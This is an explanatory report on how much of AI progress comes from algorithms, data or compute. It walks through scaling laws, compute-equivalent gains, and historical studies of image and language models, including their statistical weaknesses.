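# Better algorithms, more data or more compute: the evidence on where gains in AI capability come from

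## The claim and how gains are counted

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which are set during training. To train a language model, developers have the network predict each next piece of a text, compare the prediction with the actual piece, and adjust every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this for billions or trillions of pieces. To make a more capable system, they can use more computation for training, use more or better data, or change the algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name the same three factors as the drivers of AI progress.

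Researchers disagree about how much algorithms, data and compute have each contributed to gains in AI capability. One view is that algorithms have contributed most, because how a system uses data matters more than how much data it sees or how many parameters it has. People who hold this view may be describing past gains, predicting future ones, or making a claim about what intelligence is.

### Three versions of the claim

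Applied to the past, the claim is that most gains so far came from better algorithms. People who make it often cite *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI's 2020 post presenting Hernandez and Brown's results. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44. Moore's law, the long-run fall in the price of computation, would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same years. OpenAI concluded that, on tasks with heavy recent investment, algorithmic progress had yielded more than "classical hardware efficiency". This comparison covers only the price of computation. Developers also bought far more of it, and Hernandez and Brown cite a 300,000-fold rise in the computation used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, which is far larger than the 44-fold gain from algorithms.

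As a forecast, the claim is that future gains will come mostly from algorithms, whatever drove past gains. Its boldest form is the "software intelligence explosion". *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes this as a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the software, which makes them better researchers. Someone could think compute drove most of the last decade's gains and still expect such a loop, or credit algorithms with those gains and think the easy discoveries are gone.

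The thesis about intelligence is that it consists of learning a lot from little data. Researchers call this ability sample efficiency, and a learner has more of it if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill. On this account, a system that needs a million examples is less intelligent than one that needs ten, even if the two end up equally skilled. Evidence that more compute made systems more capable could not refute the thesis, because a defender can answer that the compute increased their skill but not their intelligence. Nearly all the published measurements are also of compute rather than data, and a method can use less of one but more of the other.

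### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers tend to work as if the available computation were constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Methods that can use it then overtake those that experts refined by hand.

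Sutton supports this with four examples. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, but also learned from games against themselves, a method called self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

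Sutton's essay is partly a claim about which algorithms win, so it is less of a defeat for algorithms than its reputation suggests. Search and learning are algorithms that someone had to invent, and so are the hidden Markov models that won in speech and the convolutional networks that won in vision. Sutton opposes algorithms that contain their designers' knowledge of the domain. He ranks methods by how far they keep improving as computation grows, so a researcher who finds a design that makes better use of each additional chip is doing what he recommends.

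The two sides still disagree about cause. Sutton holds that the growth of computation is the ultimate reason for progress, and that an idea that helps only at a fixed amount of computation gives a temporary advantage. His view of intelligence is closer to the other side's than one might expect, because he ends by asking for agents that can "discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. However, he does not ask that they discover from little data, and he lists huge training sets among the reasons for deep learning's success in speech. His four histories all show that scalable methods tend to win, but he measures nothing, so they cannot show what fraction of the improvement came from the method and what fraction from the scale.

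### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Language models process text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six comes from the operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to calculate corrections to the parameters takes another four.

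Loss is the average error of a model's predictions on text it has not seen, and lower is better. For each token, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 13.5 percent, on the right token.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

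L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs.

- E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still suffer, because text is partly unpredictable. It acts as a floor: however large N and D become, the loss stays above it.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a finite network. Even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor, by less as N grows.
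- B/D^β is the penalty for finite training. The model has taken a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They traced the trouble to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their version is

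L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Because the exponents are small, halving the data penalty takes about 6.7 times as many tokens, and halving the parameter penalty takes about 7.3 times as many parameters. An algorithm that extracted more from each token would lower B or raise β. Halving B would reduce the data penalty as much as training on 6.7 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues urged that future methods aim to raise both exponents. However, B is the least precisely estimated constant. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value.

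The formula covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later phases that shape behaviour and reasoning, often through reinforcement learning. It also applies only to training for at most about one epoch, a full pass over the dataset, so D counts fresh tokens. Its constants are specific to a particular body of text. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a finding by researchers at DeepSeek that higher-quality data shifts the best balance towards fewer tokens per parameter. E also differs from one body of text to another, so a researcher who wants to show that a new dataset is better has to use a common test rather than compare the loss on the new dataset with the loss on the old one.

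Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula so they could divide a fixed compute budget between N and D. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier advised putting most of any new compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier and much larger model. The loss figures below come from putting the two models' sizes into the corrected formula.

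| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Parameter penalty | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Data penalty | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss a little, but its extra training data lowers it by more. The net difference in loss looks tiny, yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Part of that margin may come from the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments. Hoffmann and colleagues changed it too, and found in smaller tests that the change helped.

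Chinchilla's gain is hard to attribute to either algorithms or data alone. It came from a better training recipe at constant compute, so the usual accounting treats it as algorithmic. But the recipe consisted of using nearly five times as much data. That is progress in efficiency when measured by compute, though someone who equates intelligence with learning from little data has no reason to call it that.

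The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model far past that ratio because a small model is cheaper to run.

The formula has a known weakness, too. It adds the parameter penalty to the data penalty, which means that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large grids of training runs and found that it does not hold. Raising N and D together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They put the two penalties inside a bracket and raised the bracket to a fitted power k:

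L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is the old formula when k equals 1. Letting k vary cut the average error in predicting runs well beyond the fitted range from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on their own grid, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent on the other grid. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the original formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grows. So the original formula is a good guide to loss within the range of the experiments, but a weaker one for dividing credit between parameters and data at the scale of the largest models.

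### Gains in units of compute

Improvements in algorithms have no natural unit. A new network design may add two points on one exam and eight on another, and nobody can say whether that is a bigger improvement than another design's five points on a third. The usual solution is to convert each improvement into the compute that would have had the same effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines this compute-equivalent gain. Researchers train one model by the old method and another with the improvement, using the same compute C for each. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the improved model's performance. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

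In Chinchilla's case, for example, the corrected formula implies that a developer who kept Gopher's 280 billion parameters would have needed about 540 billion tokens to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training would have taken 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP, against 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, a gain of about 1.5 times. This figure assumes that the developer would have added tokens without changing the model's size. It also depends on what counts as the old method. Davidson and colleagues require the baseline to make optimal use of its compute, so under a strict reading of their rule, correcting a poor balance between parameters and tokens counts as no gain. Ho, however, counts the same correction among the largest innovations of the period.

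The gain also varies with the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that further training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text improved results as much as using about 5 times the compute on science and engineering benchmarks, and more than 67 times on mathematics benchmarks. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore specific to a measure, a family of models and a scale. Davidson and colleagues call it a rough guide to an improvement's significance.

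Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth by multiplying training compute by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed baseline method. Hernandez and Brown explain it by imagining the methods of 2012 scaled up until they match the systems of 2018, using more compute, the larger networks and extra data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The effective compute of the 2018 systems is the compute this would take. OpenAI compares the measure to adjusting money for inflation, since an operation in 2019 achieved more than one in 2012.

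### Why "algorithmic progress" is usually a residual

Researchers can count or at least estimate compute, but they cannot count algorithms, so most studies work by subtraction. They measure how much performance improved, work out how much of that extra compute explains, and credit algorithms with the rest. Hernandez and Brown describe an early example, Katja Grace's work on chess and Go programs. Grace estimated from the literature how many rating points a doubling of hardware was worth, and attributed to software every point that Moore's law did not explain. Studies of language models do much the same with more statistics. They collect released models, estimate the compute behind each, and then estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls each year.

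The remainder includes everything that changed over the years apart from compute, such as new network designs, cleaner text, synthetic data written by other models, and tuning towards popular benchmarks. It also includes errors in the compute estimates. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, can make the remainder very large. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. The gain looks so large because the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

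Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes gains from algorithms, data quality and training techniques together, and notes that people often call the total "algorithmic progress". Ho thinks this name is probably a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the total. Software progress is a safer term for everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. It consists of algorithmic progress in the narrow sense (improvements to the network's architecture, the optimiser and the training procedure) and data improvement (choosing, cleaning, writing or generating better training data).

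If the remainder is mostly data improvement, a high rate of software progress shows that developers have found better things to teach their systems, but it is little evidence of how well those systems learn. OpenAI's image-recognition measure largely avoids this problem because its rules allow no training data other than ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures. No such rule exists for language models, so separating the effects of data and algorithms takes controlled experiments such as ablations, in which researchers remove or revert one component and measure how much it contributed.

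### What "mainly" depends on

The effects of compute and software multiply, so even if the rate of software progress were known, dividing the credit between them would take logarithms. If compute grows fivefold in a year and software makes each operation three times as productive, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Subtraction cannot divide the credit, because taking away either factor would remove most of the growth. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, log 15 = log 5 + log 3. Compute's share is log 5 / log 15, or about 59 percent, and software's is about 41 percent.

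The fivefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and is the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020. The software figure is the disputed one. Published estimates are mostly several-fold a year, with very wide margins of error. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

| Software progress per year | Share of compute | Share of software |
|---|---|---|
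| 2× | 70% | 30% |
| 3× | 59% | 41% |
| 5× | 50% | 50% |
| 10× | 41% | 59% |
| 50× | 29% | 71% |

So whether progress comes "mainly" from software depends on whether the rate is above or below 5, and the evidence allows either. Epoch AI writes on its trends page that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale", but the best guess from Ho, at the same institute, implies that software supplies the larger share.

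The answer also depends on what software is compared with. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. On a log scale, compute supplied about 80 percent of that rise. Comparing their 44-fold efficiency gain to 2019 with the 11-fold gain from Moore's law instead gives software about 61 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the second leaves out the money developers spent on more chips. It can therefore show whether algorithms improved faster than hardware got cheaper, but not where the total gain came from. Hernandez and Brown suspected that 25 was too low, because their method doesn't count breakthroughs that make a capability possible for the first time. However, the true figure would have to be 300,000 for software to match compute's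 contribution on the log scale.

All these shares assume that the two factors are independent, so that an improvement multiplies effective compute by the same amount at every scale. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a new method would then shift the whole curve sideways without changing its slope. But some improvements are scale-dependent, which means their compute-equivalent gain grows or shrinks as training compute grows. Controlled tests suggest that these include a few of the most important improvements. If a method is worth 6 times the compute in a small run and 26 times in a larger one, the rise from 6 to 26 required both the invention and the larger run, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

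## Records of past models, 2012 to 2023

Early attempts to measure how much software contributed to AI progress mostly used systems that other people had already built. This approach is cheap and covers many years. But the builders changed algorithms, data and scale at the same time, so every estimate depends on how the researcher separates their effects.

### Older fields of computing

In 2013 Katja Grace compared gains from algorithms and hardware in six areas: solving logical satisfiability (SAT) problems, playing games, factoring numbers, simulating physics, operations research and machine learning. As Hernandez and Brown quote her, gains from algorithms were "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large as those from hardware progress", and they arrived in small steps. She called her figures optimistic because fast-moving problems attract attention and problems with good measures probably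 improve faster. If her percentages count doublings, as her method for chess suggests, image recognition later gained more from algorithms, relative to hardware, than her six areas did. Its 44-fold gain from algorithms is about 160 percent of the gain from Moore's law on a log scale. Both comparisons leave out any increase in spending on computation.

In some of these fields, researchers can test how much software and hardware each contributed by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for SAT solvers. Programs from 2019 running on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers, which suggests that software and hardware had contributed about equally. A similar test is much more expensive for neural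 networks, because testing an old design at modern scale requires a modern training run.

### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown avoided that expense by reversing the comparison. They took AlexNet's 2012 accuracy as a fixed target and measured how little compute later networks needed to reach it. The target was 79.1 percent "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the network's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the pictures. For 15 later networks, mostly open-source versions with their recommended settings, they found how many passes over the training pictures each needed, then multiplied that by the number of pictures and the operations per picture to get the total compute.

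| Network | Passes over ImageNet | Operations per picture (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The 44-fold gain over seven years means that the required compute halved every 16 months. Most of EfficientNet's gain came from needing 4 passes instead of 90. All of GoogLeNet's gain came from fewer passes, since it used more operations on each picture than AlexNet did. Hernandez and Brown call the reduction in passes data efficiency, and the networks did learn more each time they processed a picture. However, they all trained on the same collection of pictures, so the gain shows that they needed less repetition but not that they needed fewer distinct examples.

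The figure of 44 depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet had almost finished improving after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate, the size of each parameter adjustment, fell during training. Under the usual schedule, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. They used a smoother schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. But designers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, so more tuning could only have increased the gain.

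Hernandez and Brown found faster gains on other tasks. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current language models, overtook Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, at English-to-French translation about 20 percent of the way through its training. By then it had used about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, against 4.0 × 10¹⁹ for Seq2Seq, a 61-fold gain in efficiency in three years.

| Task | Systems compared | Gain | Period | Halving time |
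|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Seq2Seq and Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT and Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five and its rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

The Go and Dota 2 figures are weak evidence of the pace of a whole field, because in each case one research group improved on its own recent system. Hernandez and Brown treat those rates as a different regime. Part of the gain in Dota 2, a team video game, came from training on a fixed version of the game rather than from better algorithms. The first system had to keep adapting during its ten-month run because the game's makers issued an update about every two weeks, while the second trained only on the final version.

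### Dividing the credit among image models

Results based on a fixed target also depend on which target is chosen. VGG-11, another of the 15 networks, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed about 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's level, so on this measure it was a step backwards. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed to get the first guess right for 60 percent of pictures halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 0.67 months for 88 percent. An old design may need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a demanding target, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from new designs. When the target is easy, the old design can reach it with a little extra compute, and algorithms look less important.

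Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one formula to the published results of more than a hundred image models, with no single target. Leaving out random noise, it is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₀ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₀ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(data)

P is the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is right, and data is the number of pictures in the training set. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, a shortage of effective compute or effective data limits accuracy. The year terms capture any improvement in later models that compute and data alone don't explain.

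Comparing the effect of a year with the effect of extra compute gives the rate of progress. Effective compute doubles every ln 2 × α_compute/α_year years, which is about eight months with the central estimates of 0.154 and 0.159. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many resampled versions of the data and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. At the average, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, and across the interval the growth ranges from 1.4-fold to 10-fold. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months is within the interval.

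A rate does not say how much of the improvement between two particular models came from algorithms. For that, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has both a better algorithm and more compute than an old one, and that the four possible combinations would have these accuracies:

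| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 60% | 70% |
| New algorithm | 66% | 84% |

The total gain is 24 points. If the compute changes first, it adds 10 points and the algorithm then adds 14. If the algorithm changes first, it adds 6 and the compute then adds 18. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over both orders, which credits compute with 14 points (58 percent) and the algorithm with 10 (42 percent). With three factors there are six orders to average over.

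The Shapley method always produces shares that add up to the total, but it does so by convention. In the example, the separate effects of 10 and 6 points leave 8 points that appear only when both changes happen together, and the method gives half of those to each change. When an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, an equal split is a reasonable way to share credit, but it is not evidence that each factor caused half of the joint effect.

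Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 design, to algorithms and 35 percent to compute. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much later and larger model, the shares are 42 percent for algorithms, 44 percent for compute and 15 percent for more data. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, two models from the middle of the period, the share for algorithms is only 25 percent. Across all the pairs of models, that share ranges from 25 to 70 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute mattered about equally, with algorithms ahead in the early years and compute ahead later.

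Their formula also separates algorithms that make better use of compute from those that make better use of data. The first kind explains 4 to 11 times as much of the gain in performance as the second. Effective data grew by an estimated 38 percent a year, with an interval from −47 to 134 percent. Taken literally, these results count against the view that progress came from using data better, but the formula measures data by the size of the training set. A network that needs 4 passes over the same pictures instead of 90 therefore counts as saving compute, even though Hernandez and Brown describe the same change as data efficiency.

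The dataset was also too small to estimate the data terms reliably. In about 5 percent of the resampled datasets, the fit gave unrealistic values until Erdil and Besiroglu added prior assumptions about the size of the constants. They also assumed a constant pace of improvement because they had too few early models to detect a change, so their result is not evidence that the pace was steady.

Andrej Karpathy's 2022 reconstruction of a 1989 network that read handwritten digits is a more direct test of learning from limited data. He updated the loss function, the optimiser and other parts of the training procedure, and cut the error rate by about 60 percent without more data or compute. But a miniature version of a modern image Transformer did poorly when he gave it the same compute as the old network. Some of the best modern designs seem to work well only at large scale.

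Florian Dorner measured sample efficiency in reinforcement learning directly, by counting how much experience a system needed to reach a given score. Ho and colleagues report that his 2021 study covered Atari games and simulated physical control tasks, and that the experience required halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score. This is probably the closest the historical record comes to supporting the claim about learning from little data. But the study covered only games and simulations, and a system can reduce the experience it needs by using more compute on each piece of it.

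### Language models on WikiText and Penn Treebank

The main historical study of language models is by Ho and colleagues, who adapted Erdil and Besiroglu's method to text. They collected over 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 models that they evaluated themselves. Around 231 had the publication date, parameter count, number of training tokens and test score that the analysis needed. The score was perplexity on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, three standard test texts. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4. To keep a few papers from dominating, they used at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more.

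Their "algorithmic progress" is software progress in the wide sense, but only in pre-training. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let both of its penalties shrink with time:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the new constants. As time passes, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens performs like an older model with more parameters trained on more tokens. Effective parameters double every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

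Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula. They tested each one by repeatedly fitting it to all the models but one and predicting the loss of the model left out. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each of the three test texts but the same rates of progress for all of them. It explained about 91 percent of the variation in loss among the models left out. This version omits E, the floor, because they could not determine it from their data. They report that including E made little difference to the halving times.

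In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At a halving every eight months, the same result takes about a third as much compute as it did a year earlier. They revised the figures for the version they presented later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their preferred formula then gave 6.1 months, and pooling the estimates from all the formulas gave 7.5 months. They kept "approximately every 8 months" as the headline figure.

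Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a cumulative gain of about 22,000-fold, since nine years contain 14.4 doublings of 7.5 months each and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The data don't directly show a gain that large, or even one of 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues are cautious about it because some old methods worked well only in small models and some new ones help only in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes later experiments in which two changes, whose value grows with scale, accounted for most of such a gain.

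The extrapolation is also extremely sensitive to the rate. At 22.5 months per halving, the slow end of the pooled interval, the cumulative gain over nine years would be only about 28-fold. At 1.7 months, the fast end, it would be about 10¹⁹-fold, which is more than the range of compute in the dataset. The size of that gain supports the scepticism Ho and colleagues express about the fastest estimates.

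Compute contributed more than the 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that the physical compute behind leading models grew about a million-fold over the same years, so the two gains together increased effective compute about 22-billion-fold. On a log scale, compute accounts for 58 percent of that increase, which Ho and colleagues round up to "slightly under two-thirds". The million-fold figure is loose. It is based on compute doubling every six months, which over nine years would give only a 260,000-fold increase and lower compute's share to 56 percent.

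A Shapley analysis gave compute a larger lead. The table shows some of the pairs in the conference version. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved kind of RNN.

| Models compared | More parameters | More data | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| RNN (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 48% | 21% | 32% |
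| RNN (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 55% | 24% | 22% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 62% | 25% | 13% |

Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the gains to compute and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. This suggests that larger models and larger datasets together contributed more than everything else that changed. It cannot show that compute mattered more than data, because "compute" here includes the extra text used in larger training runs.

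The share credited to software falls over the period, but that doesn't mean software progress slowed. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, and in every case the estimated pace was faster afterwards, clearly for 2017 and only slightly for the other years. They think the share fell because developers began buying compute much faster around 2018.

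They also estimated that, at the compute budgets of the largest models, the Transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 times over the other designs in the dataset, with a 90 percent interval from 4.3 to 34.5. That is about 23 percent of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale, or nearly two years of progress. They could not check whether progress had been equally fast without the Transformer, because fitting the formula to the other designs alone gave an interval for the halving time from −11.7 to 8.0 months, which is too wide to be informative.

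The other innovation they singled out was Chinchilla's balance between parameters and tokens. In the first version, they estimated that it was equivalent to using 2 to 4 times the compute, which the accompanying web article, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, equated with 8 to 16 months of progress. The conference version lowered the estimate to between 1.25 and 1.6 times. If the compute needed halves every eight months, that is about three to five months of progress.

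### Better use of parameters or better use of data

The table has no column for parameter efficiency because Ho and colleagues found it was almost always zero. In the conference version, they estimate a, which governs parameter efficiency, at −0.001 and b, which governs data efficiency, at 0.038. With β at 0.030, effective data doubled about every 6.6 months, so a given number of tokens was equivalent to about 3.5 times as many a year earlier. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that nearly all the software progress in language models from 2012 to 2023 came from using data better. That would fit the claim better than any other result in the historical record.

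Ho and colleagues don't trust this division. When they refitted the formula to resampled data, high values of a came with low values of b, and vice versa. The sum of the two was positive in 95 percent of the refits, so there was good evidence of overall progress but little evidence about which term accounted for it. Neither constant was statistically significant alone. Ho later wrote in the Epoch AI post that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result, shifting most of the gain to parameter efficiency, but the overall rate changed much less.

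Choosing better text also raises effective data, so even a reliable estimate of b would not show that algorithms had become more data-efficient. Ho and colleagues cite other researchers who reproduced a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training mix, without increasing the total amount of text, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Much of that improvement may come from training on text that resembles the test, since WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, but in a historical fit it would still look like better use of data.

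The image and language studies also disagree. Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms for image models mostly made compute go further and did little to make data go further, while Ho and colleagues found that nearly all of the gain in language models came from using data more efficiently. One study's formula has a compute term where the other's has a parameter term. But both groups had trouble estimating the separate terms, so neither result is strong evidence about how learning improved.

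### How firm the eight-month figure is

Some of the measured progress may come from changes in testing. Splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words can lower perplexity by about 30 percent in an otherwise unchanged model. Later models also used more of the preceding text to predict each token. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the drop in loss from this longer context was 10 to 60 percent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. They consider the longer context partly an algorithmic achievement, because it required new methods. They think the overall gains are too large to be explained by changes in testing. When they adjusted for differences in vocabulary size, the halving time was 5.5 months, close to their main result.

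Ho and colleagues also made a simpler check by finding models that matched an earlier model's score and comparing the compute directly. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large language model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For a later model called ALiBi, it halved every 16.6 months. At those rates, the gain over nine years would be about 600-fold or 90-fold, far below 22,000. The comparison uses only a handful of models and its result changes with the choice of reference, so they put more weight on the fitted formula. However, the comparison doesn't need scaling exponents, which are the weakest part of the main estimate.

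The published uncertainty grew between the two versions. The first abstract gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, and the conference abstract gave a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. As annual rates, these are 1.8 to 5.3 times a year and 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho attributes the wider interval to updated data. But much of the apparent widening comes from including uncertainty about the formula itself in the abstract's interval. The first abstract's interval covers only the preferred formula, whereas the conference abstract's pools many formulas. The first version also had a pooled interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months for the ten best formulas, and the preferred formula's interval in the conference version is only 3.3 to 11.3 months.

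The wider interval weakens the conclusion that compute contributed more. If compute doubles every six months, software contributes the larger share whenever its halving time is shorter than six months. Most of the original interval was above six months. The later interval extends far above and below it, and the preferred estimate is 6.1 months. The Shapley results still favour compute, but they come from the central estimates of one formula, and Ho and colleagues offer them only as an illustration.

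Parker Whitfill, an economist, later found a bug in the study's code. According to Ho, it changed the numbers very little and did not cause the wider interval. Whitfill makes a much more serious criticism in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). He points out that the formula gives all models from the same date the same software quality, although some developers have better methods than others and can take this into account when they decide how large a training run to pay for.

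This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their low losses make data look more valuable than it is, so the estimate of β is too high. The estimated rate of progress, which is b divided by β, is then too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the estimate of β is too low and progress looks too fast. Whitfill simulated both cases using the study's dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The standard method estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which he had to assume.

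Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues actually overestimated the rate. In experiments that keep the algorithm the same, β is about 0.37, but they estimated it at about 0.04. If selection explained the whole gap, they would have overstated the rate about ninefold. The compute needed would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already offered one, which is that about 80 percent of their models with known compute lie in a range where shallow and steep scaling curves are hard to tell apart.

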